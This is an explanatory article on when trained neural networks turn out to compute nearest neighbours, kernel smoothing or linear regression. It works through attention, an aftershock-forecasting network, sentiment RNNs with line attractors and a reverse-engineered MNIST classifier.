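# Neural networks found to compute nearest neighbours or linear regression

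## Nearest neighbours, linear regression and three meanings of "equivalent"

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its numerical settings come from training on examples, not from a programmer. Networks with thousands or millions of these settings make forecasts, sort images and write text, usually in ways nobody can describe in plain terms. But in some cases, researchers have looked inside a trained network, or compared its outputs with those of simpler methods, and found something close to a technique from an introductory statistics course. Two techniques recur in these cases. Nearest neighbours finds the most similar past examples and averages their answers, while linear regression fits a straight line. The cases include an earthquake model, a small image classifier, forecasting models, models for tables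 and image generators.

Researchers use "equivalent" in at least three ways, and how surprising such a finding is depends on which one they mean. To tell them apart, readers need to know roughly what a network contains and what nearest neighbours and linear regression compute.

### What a trained network is

The basic unit of a network is a neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve $\sigma$:

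$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p + b)$$

A single neuron with an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 is the same as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A layer is a set of neurons that all work on the same inputs, and a deep network passes the outputs of each layer to the next. Without the curve, a stack of layers, however large, computes only one weighted sum of the original inputs.

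The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples, and after training they normally stay fixed. The numbers the neurons produce, called activations, vary with the input.

Anyone with a network's parameters can calculate every activation, but those numbers alone don't reveal which algorithm the network uses. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm by reverse-engineering the network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe two stages: finding the smallest part of the network that drives its behaviour on a task (a circuit), and working out what algorithm that part carries out. Some researchers start from the circuit, while others start from a list of candidate algorithms and look for each one inside the network. The second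 approach works only if the list includes the right algorithm.

### Four simple methods and three data points

Suppose the only data are three examples, each an input $x$ with an answer $y$: (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 5). The task is to predict $y$ for a new $x$.

The k-nearest-neighbours method (kNN) finds the $k$ stored examples closest to the new input and averages their answers:

$$\hat y(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i$$

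Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of those $k$ neighbours. With $k = 2$ and $x = 2.6$, the neighbours are the points at 2 and 3, so the prediction is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. If the answers are categories, the method takes the most common one instead. Meila (2026), in *Lecture I Predictors*, notes that kNN has no parameters to estimate and no training phase, but must store all the data.

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs plus an intercept, $\hat y = \beta_0 + \sum_j x_j\beta_j$. The least-squares version chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error on the examples. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the inputs (with a column of ones for the intercept) and $y$ holds the answers, the solution is

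$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

provided that the inverse exists. For the three points this gives a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of about 0.67. At $x = 2.6$ the line predicts about 4.57, which is very close to the 4.5 from kNN.

At $x = 10$ the two predictions are no longer close. The two nearest neighbours are still the points at 2 and 3, so kNN again predicts 4.5, while the line predicts about 15.7. *Overview of Supervised Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, explains that the linear model assumes a great deal about the data and gives stable predictions that may be wrong, whereas kNN assumes little and is often accurate but can be unstable. The three points also show this instability, since the kNN prediction jumps from 3 to 4.5 as $x$ passes 2 and the second-nearest neighbour changes from the point at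 1 to the point at 3.

Two relatives of these methods will matter later. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, which keeps noisy data, or inputs that nearly duplicate one another, from producing wild estimates. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the formula as

$$\hat w_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and a larger $\lambda$ means a heavier penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ it is ordinary least squares. If one first subtracts the averages from the three inputs and the three answers, so that the penalty does not touch the intercept, then $\lambda = 1$ shrinks the slope from 1.5 to 1.

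The kernel smoother is a soft version of kNN. It averages over all the examples and gives the closer ones more weight. In the form that Nadaraya and Watson each proposed in 1964,

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_i \frac{K_h(x_i - x)}{\sum_j K_h(x_j - x)}\, y_i$$

The kernel $K_h$ falls as the distance grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth $h$. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K_h(u) \propto \exp(-\|u\|^2/2h^2)$. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) notes that a kernel that gives equal weight to the $k$ nearest examples and none to the rest reproduces kNN exactly.

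| Method | Prediction at x = 2.6 | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| kNN, k = 2 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Least squares | 4.57 | 15.67 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 4.27 | 11.67 |
| Gaussian kernel smoother, h = 0.5 | 4.59 | 5.00 |

Someone who could query an unknown program only near $x = 2.6$ could hardly tell whether it was running kNN, least squares or the kernel smoother, because a little measurement noise would hide the differences. More data of the same kind would make them even harder to distinguish. With a thousand points spread closely along a line between 1 and 3, the jumps in kNN would shrink until its predictions followed the line almost everywhere in that range. Agreement on familiar inputs therefore cannot show which algorithm the program uses. A single query at $x = 10$ distinguishes the algorithms much better, although kNN and the kernel smoother still differ there by only half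 a unit.

The methods split at $x = 10$ because they weight the stored answers differently. Each of the four predicts a weighted sum of those answers. In kNN and the kernel smoother, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a prediction can never leave the range of the answers, here 2 to 5. The least-squares weights at $x = 10$ are about −3.67, 0.33 and 4.33. They also add up to 1, but the negative weight lets the prediction go far above the largest answer.

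### Attention as a kernel smoother

Many of the networks in question are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer works on a sequence of items called tokens, which may be pieces of words, numbers or rows of a table. Its characteristic operation is attention, which moves information between tokens. From each token's activations the network computes three vectors by multiplying with learned weight matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for one query is

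$$\text{Attention}(q) = \sum_j \frac{\exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q^\top k_r/\sqrt{d})}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers in each key. The dot product $q^\top k_j$ scores the match between the query and each key. The softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is a weighted average of the values. A transformer usually runs several such operations side by side in each layer, and each of them is called a head.

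This is the Nadaraya–Watson formula with keys in place of inputs and values in place of answers. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) introduces attention in this way, as the 1964 estimator with a weighting function that training can shape. Santos and colleagues give the short derivation for the Gaussian case. Suppose that the query and all the keys have length 1. Then $\tfrac12\|k_j - q\|^2 = 1 - k_j^\top q$, and so

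$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|k_j - q\|^2}{2h^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{h^2}\right)\exp\left(\frac{k_j^\top q}{h^2}\right)$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their total. This leaves softmax attention with $h^2 = \sqrt{d}$. But standard attention does not require the keys to have the same length, and when their lengths differ, a longer key gets more weight than its distance from the query alone would give it. The operation is still a kernel smoother, with $\exp(q^\top k/\sqrt d)$ as its kernel, but the kernel now depends on more than distance.

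*Soft k-NN* (Cho, 2020) applies a softmax to the negative squared distances multiplied by a constant $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the nearest example gets all the weight, so the smoother becomes a lookup that returns that example's answer. On the three points, a Gaussian bandwidth of 0.1 already gives 5.00 at $x = 2.6$, which is the answer stored at $x = 3$, while a bandwidth of 10 gives 3.67, close to the plain average of all three answers. Cho also builds kNN for larger $k$ from successive layers. Each layer adds a large penalty to the neighbours that earlier layers picked, so it selects the next-nearest one.

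The softmax makes this adjustment possible. *In-context learning* means making predictions for a new task from examples in the input, without changing the network's weights. Here the input could be the three points followed by 2.6 as the query. Zhao writes the prediction as $\hat y_\star = T_\theta(C_n, x_\star)$, where $C_n$ is the list of examples, $x_\star$ the query and $\theta$ the fixed parameters. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) compares softmax attention with linear attention, a variant without the softmax, on such tasks. A narrower window around the query reduces systematic error but makes the prediction more sensitive to noise in a few answers. Training can balance the two by rescaling the softmax scores. In linear attention, rescaling the scores doesn't change the relative weights on the answers, so it cannot narrow the window.

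This does not make a transformer a nearest-neighbour program. The classical smoother measures similarity by plain distance between inputs, whereas attention, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) stresses, learns its measure of similarity from the answers. If training produced a similarity score that ignored $x$, the same formula would return 3.67 for every query on the three points. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) also note, in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, that when queries and keys come from different learned mappings, they do not share a space in which distance has a geometric meaning.

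Stacking layers complicates the comparison further, because the keys and queries in a later layer depend on activations that earlier layers have mixed from many tokens. The kernel therefore changes with the input and from layer to layer, which is why Zhao warns against reading too much into the word "kernel". A stack of layers may also carry out an algorithm that no single layer performs. In linear regression, for instance, the inverse matrix in the formula makes the weight on each example depend on all the others, and a single attention step does not solve for those dependencies. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cubit*, treat the missing inverse as the main difference between attention and kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge regression that works with similarities between examples. They propose a new type of layer that includes the inverse.

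### Three meanings of "equivalent"

In the weakest sense, a network and a simple rule are equivalent if they give nearly the same outputs on a stated set of inputs. This is called behavioural equivalence, and the simple rule is then a surrogate for the network. Researchers can test for it by comparing outputs, preferably including some inputs where rival rules disagree, as kNN and least squares do at $x = 10$.

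Cognitive scientists have long drawn a similar distinction, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) attributes to Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. Two least-squares programs can be equivalent in only the weak sense. One can find the slope for the three points by solving the equation directly, while the other starts at zero and improves its guess step by step, passing through 0.75, 1.125 and 1.3125 on the way to 1.5. Given enough steps, their outputs match at every $x$, including $x = 10$, but their intermediate numbers differ.

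Mechanistic equivalence means that the network's internal steps correspond to the steps of the surrogate. Showing this requires intervention, which means changing an internal quantity and checking that the output changes as the surrogate predicts. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervene this way on networks trained to track whether the number of ones in a sequence so far is odd or even. They copy the activations of a few neurons from a run on one sequence into a run on another, and check whether the output switches to match the first sequence. If it does, those neurons carry the odd-or-even information.

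All 30 of their networks were 100 per cent accurate. The smallest group of neurons that passed the test (at a success rate above 90 per cent) had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This is good evidence that accuracy does not determine the circuit, but weaker evidence that the networks use different algorithms, since two networks could follow the same procedure and spread it over different numbers of neurons.

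Sun and Toneva provide a cleaner case, because they knew the algorithms in advance. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each procedure into 100 different transformers, and all 600 reached at least 96 per cent accuracy. They then scored pairs of networks from 0 to 1 on how closely their internal activations matched. Pairs that shared a procedure scored high. The average across all pairs of sorting networks was 0.43, compared with 0.01 for pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted. Because the researchers chose each network's algorithm, the results show that near-identical behaviour can come from different algorithms, but not how often ordinary training produces such pairs.

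Formal equivalence means that a network can be rewritten in the form of another method, whatever the network has learned. The evidence for it is a proof and the assumptions behind that proof. The link between attention and kernel smoothing, for example, holds for a transformer with random weights as well as for a trained one, so it is not by itself a reason to think that a particular network has learned to find useful neighbours.

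## Networks that a simple regression on the inputs reproduces

### A single neuron for aftershocks

After a large earthquake, smaller shocks follow for months. Seismologists have good rules for how quickly these aftershocks die away and how large the biggest one is likely to be, but forecasting where they will occur is harder. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (*Nature*, 2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast these locations.

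The network had to predict whether at least one aftershock would occur within about a year in each 5 km cube of ground around 118 large earthquakes. Its 12 inputs were the absolute values of the six independent components of the stress change that the earthquake caused in the cube, and the negatives of those values. The negative copies add no information, because training can reverse the sign of a weight. The inputs fed six hidden layers of 50 neurons and a final logistic neuron that gave a probability, for a total of 13,451 parameters.

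The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). The forecast gives each cube a score, and a score above a chosen cutoff counts as a "yes". A lower cutoff catches more of the cubes with aftershocks but also wrongly flags more of the others. The curve plots the share of aftershock cubes caught against the share of other cubes wrongly flagged, for every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks scores higher than a randomly chosen cube without them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

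On earthquakes held back from training, the network scored 0.849. The Coulomb failure stress change, a widely used estimate of whether an earthquake has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping, scored 0.583. The network's yes-or-no predictions were still poor. At a cutoff of 0.5, only 6 per cent of the cubes it flagged contained aftershocks.

DeVries and colleagues also tested simpler quantities. Two of them, the maximum change in shear stress and the von Mises yield criterion (a measure of how strongly stress distorts the rock), each scored about 0.847 without any network. When the researchers left out the deepest cubes and trained a new network, both quantities scored 0.838 and the network scored 0.833. The network scored higher in 18 of 20 further tests on reshuffled data. Its advantage over a single stress quantity was therefore small and depended on the choice of data.

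For two idealised faults, they then rescaled each stress quantity, passed it through an S-shaped curve and compared the resulting map with the network's forecast. The two quantities above and the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components each explained more than 98 per cent of the variance in the network's output. This is evidence that each quantity can reproduce the network's behaviour, but only on a narrow set of inputs. The maps were averaged over different fault orientations, which can hide disagreements, and the 98 per cent figure does not cover the real earthquakes in the test set.

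Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, asked what the other 13,449 parameters were for. They fitted a logistic regression with two parameters and one stress quantity $x$:

$$\Pr(\text{aftershock}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-(\beta_0+\beta_1\log_{10}x)]}$$

The logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.85 with any one of the three stress quantities. AUC depends only on how the scores rank the cubes, and a rising logistic curve with one input preserves that ranking, so the regression must have the same AUC as the raw stress quantity. Mignan and Broccardo note that the original team had already published scores of about 0.85 for these quantities in 2017.

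Their second regression did without stress altogether. It used the distance $r$ from the cube to the rupture and the average slip $d$ (how far the two sides of the fault moved), both in metres:

$$\Pr(\text{aftershock}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-(10.18-2.32\log_{10}r+1.16\log_{10}d)]}$$

The regression scored 0.86. With 1 metre of slip, it gives 0.71 at a distance of 10 km and 0.19 at 100 km. These numbers are useful for ranking cubes but far too high as real-world probabilities, because the training data contained a much larger share of aftershock cubes than occurs in reality. The coefficient for distance (2.32) is twice the size of the one for slip (1.16), so the forecast depends only on the slip divided by the square of the distance, and halving the distance has the same effect as quadrupling the slip.

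*Nature* published the criticism in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. Meade (2019) answered for the original team in a one-page *Reply to* that comment. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), he wrote that the close match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper". The 2018 abstract supports him, since it includes the 98 per cent figure. But it also credits machine learning with the improved forecasts, and the 2017 results had already identified quantities that forecast equally well.

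Synced also describes a complaint from Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, who suspected that information had leaked between the training and test data because the network scored higher on the test data than on the training data. DeVries and Meade rejected this complaint. Even if Shah was right, leakage would be more likely to inflate the score of a network with thousands of parameters than that of a formula with two.

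One reason such a simple model was enough is that aftershocks become less frequent with distance from the rupture in a regular way that seismologists have long known, as Mignan (2019) points out in *Forecasting aftershocks*. The network also treated each cube as a separate row of 12 numbers, so it never received a map in which it could find spatial patterns. Even a small network for reading handwritten digits takes 784 pixels at once. Mignan was a party to the dispute, but the network's design supports him on this point.

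The network looked better against the Coulomb measure than it would have against a stronger simple rule. Weak or missing comparisons are common in this field. In *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) reviewed 77 articles and found that only 47 per cent compared the network with any baseline.

### A tie in accuracy and a shared computation

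The aftershock dispute shows that a regression can match a network's accuracy, but not that the network computes that regression. The network cannot be computing the distance-and-slip formula as written, because it receives neither distance nor slip as an input, although its stress inputs carry information about both. That formula and the stress formula are both about as accurate as the network, so accuracy alone cannot show which one the network resembles more. The 98 per cent result is better evidence because it comes from comparing outputs, but that comparison did not examine the six hidden layers.

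Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal outputs. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time may make the same mistakes, or they may make entirely different ones and disagree on 20 per cent of cases.

In a clear example from genetics, networks predicted no better than simple methods, but this tie reveals little about what the networks compute. Biologists can switch off or boost a gene in a cell and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. Several groups have trained networks to predict the result for genes, or pairs of genes, that nobody has yet tested. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models (large networks trained once on broad data and then applied to new tasks) and two other deep networks with deliberately simple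 methods. None of the seven did better than the simple methods.

*PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* gives the formula for the linear baseline:

$$\min_W \left\| X - (GWP^\top + b)\right\|^2$$

Here $X$ holds the measured gene activity, $G$ and $P$ hold lists of numbers that describe the genes and the perturbations, and $b$ is an offset. The regression only has to find the matrix $W$ that links $G$ and $P$.

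In *Systema*, a framework for testing such predictions, an even simpler baseline performed about as well as three established methods. It averages gene activity over all the perturbed cells in the training data, so it makes the same prediction for any single untested gene. The similar performance is no reason to think that the three methods compute an average, because a network could make a different prediction for every gene, some better than the average and some worse, and get the same overall score.

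Such a tie is mainly evidence about the task and how performance is measured. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep networks. But a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that foundation models do better on the measures used in several newer benchmarks, and treats the question as open.

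### A running total in networks that read reviews

Researchers have to look at a network's internal activity to find out whether it computes a regression. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative.

The obvious simple alternative is a bag-of-words model, which counts the words in a review and ignores their order. It gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the review and passes the total through a logistic curve. "Delicious" might have a weight of +2, "mediocre" −2 and "table" 0.

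The networks in the study were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a list of activations, the hidden state $h$, which it updates after each word $x_t$ by a fixed rule:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

After the last word, the network computes the score as a weighted sum of the hidden state, $w^\top h + b$. The rule $F$ is nonlinear, and the activity of individual neurons during a review looks complicated, so the researchers studied the hidden state as a whole.

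They began by looking for fixed points, which are states that do not change when the network receives no input, so that $h^* \approx F(h^*, 0)$. A computer can search for them by starting from a state that occurs in normal use and adjusting it until the update barely changes it. For each kind of network, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points. These lay close to a single curve, which ran in the direction that the final weighted sum reads out. Without input, the network quickly settled near this curve and stayed there.

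The next step was linearisation. Close to any point, a smooth curve looks like a straight line, and the same is true of the rule $F$. Near a fixed point, a small displacement $\Delta h$ from it therefore changes approximately as

$$\Delta h_t = J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

The matrix $J_{\text{rec}}$ describes how the previous displacement carries over, and $J_{\text{inp}}$ describes the effect of the new word. In this approximation, each word contributes independently, and the final state is the sum of these contributions. A word read $k$ steps before the end contributes $J_{\text{rec}}^k J_{\text{inp}}x$.

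How long that contribution lasts depends on its direction. Along certain directions (the eigenvectors of $J_{\text{rec}}$), each step multiplies the contribution by a fixed factor $\lambda$ (the eigenvalue). With $\lambda = 0.5$, only about a thousandth of a word's effect remains after ten more words. Effects along most directions in the trained networks faded quickly. But in the network described in most detail, one direction had a $\lambda$ so close to 1 that effects along it lasted on the order of 1,000 words. The average review in that dataset had about 175 words, so the first word's effect along this direction would keep roughly 84 per cent of its strength to the end.

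This slow direction ran along the curve of fixed points. Positive words pushed the state one way along it, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. If one keeps only this direction, the score becomes

$$\text{score} \approx \text{constant} + \sum_t v(x_t)$$

where $v(x)$ is the size of the push from word $x$. This is the formula for a word count. The position along the curve stores the running total, and such a line of stable states is called a line attractor in the study of dynamical systems. With more than two categories, according to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the line becomes a shape with one dimension fewer than the number of categories, such as a triangle for three.

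Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network on three sets of reviews. One was a basic ("vanilla") network, and the other three (UGRNN, GRU and LSTM) have gates, learned controls on how much of the old state to keep. Nearly all the networks had a line attractor, even though they could have represented far more complicated solutions. Their accuracy was also close to that of a word count trained on the same reviews:

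| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

The evidence for a shared computation comes from the fixed points and from how individual words push the network's state, since these figures alone would only show another tie. The researchers chose the positive and negative words by their weights in a separately trained word-count regression, so the agreement in direction links those weights to the network's internal activity.

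The match is still approximate. Over a single step, the linear version missed the network's next state by about 10 per cent. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch did far better, at about 3 per cent below the LSTM. Counting words therefore works well for this task, and the network does something close to it, but linearising the network around one fixed point does not preserve its accuracy.

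### Where the plain sum fails

Word counts cannot distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", since the two phrases contain the same words. The better recurrent networks can handle negation, and the line attractor alone does not explain how. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) investigates the rest of the mechanism.

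When they shuffled the words in the Yelp reviews, the accuracy of the gated networks fell by about 4 percentage points, to roughly that of the word count. They then built a toy language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the value of the next four. Networks trained on this language also kept a running total along a line, but the two modifier words pushed the state off the line. While the state was off the line, the same word changed the total by a different amount. After "not", for example, "good" lowered the total by 1 instead of raising it by 1.

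The GRU trained on real Yelp reviews worked in a similar way. "Not" and "extremely" pushed its state off the line, and the state drifted back over the next 5 to 10 words. Two dimensions captured 96 per cent of the variation in these sideways movements. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed those two dimensions from the state at every step, the network lost its sensitivity to context but still added up positive and negative words. This intervention is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures because it separates the running total from the correction for context inside the network.

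They also used their findings to improve the word count. In the new version, each word keeps its ordinary weight and has three extra ones. A modifier word switches on the extra weights for the words that follow, and the effect fades exponentially. Similar corrections further emphasise the beginning and end of a review, as the GRU does. On Yelp, this raised the word count's accuracy from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84. On IMDB, the improved count reached 90.75 per cent, above the GRU's 89.63 but below the LSTM's 91.59.

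The vanilla network came closest to a plain word count. Shuffling the words in the reviews did not hurt its accuracy, and it gave "awesome" nearly the same score with or without "not" before it.

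## Reverse-engineering one small image classifier from start to finish

Researchers who explain how a trained network works usually have no known answer to check their explanation against. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, created a case that has one. He took MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and replaced the digit labels using a secret rule that labelled about half the images 1 and the rest 0. He trained a small network on these labels until it reached 95.58 per cent accuracy on test images, then published the network and challenged others to recover the rule by looking inside it. He hinted that the rule fitted into one sentence and that a certain image, a handwritten "1", might be helpful.

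Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge that May. Heimersheim's write-up, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (StefanHex, 2023), describes the whole process, including the approaches that didn't work.

The network is convolutional, meaning its early layers slide small grids of weights across the image and measure how well each patch matches the grid. Two such layers produce 400 numbers. These feed a layer of 200 neurons, which feeds two outputs, one for each label, and the network picks the label with the higher output. Connecting the 400 numbers to the 200 neurons alone takes 80,000 weights, far too many to interpret one at a time.

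### Two arms in 200 dimensions

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started at the end of the network. The label depends only on the difference between the two outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the 200 activations. Subtracting one set of weights from the other therefore gives one number per neuron, which shows how strongly that neuron pushes towards label 1.

They then looked at all 200 neurons together. Each image produces 200 activations, so it is a point in a space with 200 dimensions. Principal component analysis is a way to picture such a cloud of points. It finds the direction along which the points spread out the most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most of the remaining spread, and so on. If each row of a matrix $A$ holds the activations for one image, after subtracting each neuron's average, the first direction is

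$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\|Au\|^2$$

The first two directions captured about 90 per cent of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot of the cloud along them left out little.

The points formed a V, with label 0 images at the corner and label 1 images further out along both arms. Two groups of neurons that never respond to the same image would produce this shape. Images that activate one group would lie along one arm, images that activate the other group would lie along the other arm, and images that activate neither would lie at the corner.

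### What the neurons respond to

To find out what the arms represented, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used feature visualisation. This technique searches for the input image that makes a chosen neuron respond most strongly:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a_i(\theta, x)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\theta$ is the network's fixed parameters. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others. The optimisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction raises the activation. One could instead search the dataset for images that activate the neuron, but *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that such images may share features unrelated to the neuron's response. Optimised images also have drawbacks: without extra constraints they tend to fill with fine noise that never occurs in real pictures,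 and each shows only one extreme example of what the neuron responds to.

At first, visualising whole directions in the 200-dimensional space produced nothing very clear. Visualising the neurons one by one worked better. Many of the pictures showed either the shape of a "1" or its negative, with light and dark reversed. The neurons with the "1" shape made up the right arm of the V, and those with the negative shape made up the left arm.

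The image from Casper's hint lay further along the right arm than any other image. The image at the far end of the left arm was a handwritten "0", which was not a useful clue. The visualisations suggested trying the negative of the hint image, which lined up with the left arm.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detect the particular "1" in the hint, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing useful. The neurons in the first two groups all push towards label 1, so the network gives label 0 by default when neither group responds strongly.

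### From neurons to a rule

They still needed a formula for "similar to the hint image". They tried several by trial and error and checked each in two ways: whether it separated the two labels cleanly, and whether it rose and fell with an image's position along the first principal component. The second check is more informative because it compares the formula with a continuous quantity inside the network as well as with the final yes-or-no answer. The best formula was a weighted sum of the pixels:

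$$s(x) = \sum_j x_j\left(c_j - \tfrac12\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the brightness of pixel $j$ in the new image and $c_j$ its brightness in the hint image, which serves as a template. Images with a score in a middle band get label 0, and images above or below the band get label 1. The roughly 17,000 images most similar to the template and the 14,000 most similar to its negative fall outside the band, and the other 29,000 fall inside it. (The summary at the top of the write-up gives label 0 to both groups, which is a slip.)

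This rule gives the same label as the network for 96.2 per cent of images. A simple rule could hardly match the network better, because the network gets about 4 per cent of the test images wrong, and even Casper's secret rule gives a different label that often. The comparison is rough, since the three groups add up to 60,000 images, the size of the MNIST training set, while Casper measured accuracy on the test set.

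### Why a distance and a weighted sum agree

Casper confirmed the solution, although his own rule looked different. As Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, explains, he had measured the L1 distance between each image and the template, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels:

$$D(x) = \sum_j |x_j - c_j|$$

Images at a small or large distance got label 1 and those at a medium distance got label 0.

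The two rules agree because of a simple identity. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that every pixel of the template is either black or white. Where the template is black, $|x_j - c_j|$ is just $x_j$. Where it is white, the difference is $1 - x_j$. One expression covers both cases:

$$|x_j - c_j| = c_j - 2x_j\left(c_j - \tfrac12\right)$$

Adding up all the pixels gives

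$$D(x) = \sum_j c_j - 2s(x)$$

The first term is the same for every image, so the distance is a constant minus twice the score. For example, with a four-pixel template (1, 1, 0, 0) and an image (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0), the distance is 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7 and the score is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.1 − 0 = 0.65. The constant here is 2, and 2 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.7. Any band of scores therefore corresponds to a band of distances.

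The identity can fail at the real template's grey pixels, but only where the image is also grey, and then by at most half a unit per pixel. Most MNIST pixels are pure black, so the two rules give nearly the same answer.

The identity also shows that the score is half the difference between the amount of white on the template's stroke and the amount elsewhere. With pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale, the cutoffs that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found are about −67.9 and −30.4, so an image gets label 0 if it has between 61 and 136 more units of white off the stroke than on it. The negative of a "1" is almost entirely white, and no handwritten digit really looks like that. The lowest-scoring images have a lot of white off the stroke, which is why a "0" was the most extreme of them.

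With only one stored example and this measure of distance, comparing an image with the example, as nearest neighbours does, is the same calculation as taking a weighted sum of the image's pixels, as linear regression does. A similar identity links attention to the Gaussian kernel smoother.

The last step, the band test, is nonlinear. A logistic regression on the pixels has a single cutoff, so it cannot give the same label to both ends of the scale. Two neurons would be enough if one responded to scores above −30.4 and the other to scores below −67.9. The layer has 200, far more than this task needs, which fits with the 121 that do nothing useful.

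### Switching neurons off

The evidence so far showed that certain activations rise and fall with the score. To find out whether the network uses them, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ran ablations, which overwrite some activations and leave the rest of the network running.

They began by setting the detector neurons to zero. Since these neurons push towards label 1, silencing them should have moved images towards label 0. Instead, nearly all images moved to label 1. The explanation was that the detectors for the negative have a resting level below zero. Setting them to zero raised their activity, as if they had partly detected something. (This is hard to reconcile with the list of layers in the same write-up, which has the 200 activations pass through a function that turns negative values into zero.)

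They then set each neuron to the lowest value it takes on any image in the dataset, which represents "nothing detected" whatever the neuron's resting level. This time the results matched the hypothesis. For images closer to the template, ablating the 48 template detectors reduced the network's accuracy to chance, 50 per cent, while ablating the 31 detectors for the negative had almost no effect. For images closer to the negative, the pattern reversed. This selective effect is much stronger evidence than a general drop in accuracy, which could follow from damage to almost any important part of the network.

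### Causal scrubbing

Ablation shows that a group of neurons matters, but not that the neurons carry only the information the hypothesis assigns to them. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a stricter test of the same name.

Any explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a neuron only measures how well an image matches a template, its activations on two images that match equally well should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps that the explanation allows and measures how much of the network's behaviour is preserved. The replacement values come from real inputs, so they avoid the problem that made replacing activations with zero misleading.

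In this case, the hypothesis allowed three kinds of swap:

- An unused neuron could take its activation from any image at all.
- A detector that should be inactive could take its activation from any other image on which it should be inactive.
- A detector that should be active could take its activation from an image with a similar score.

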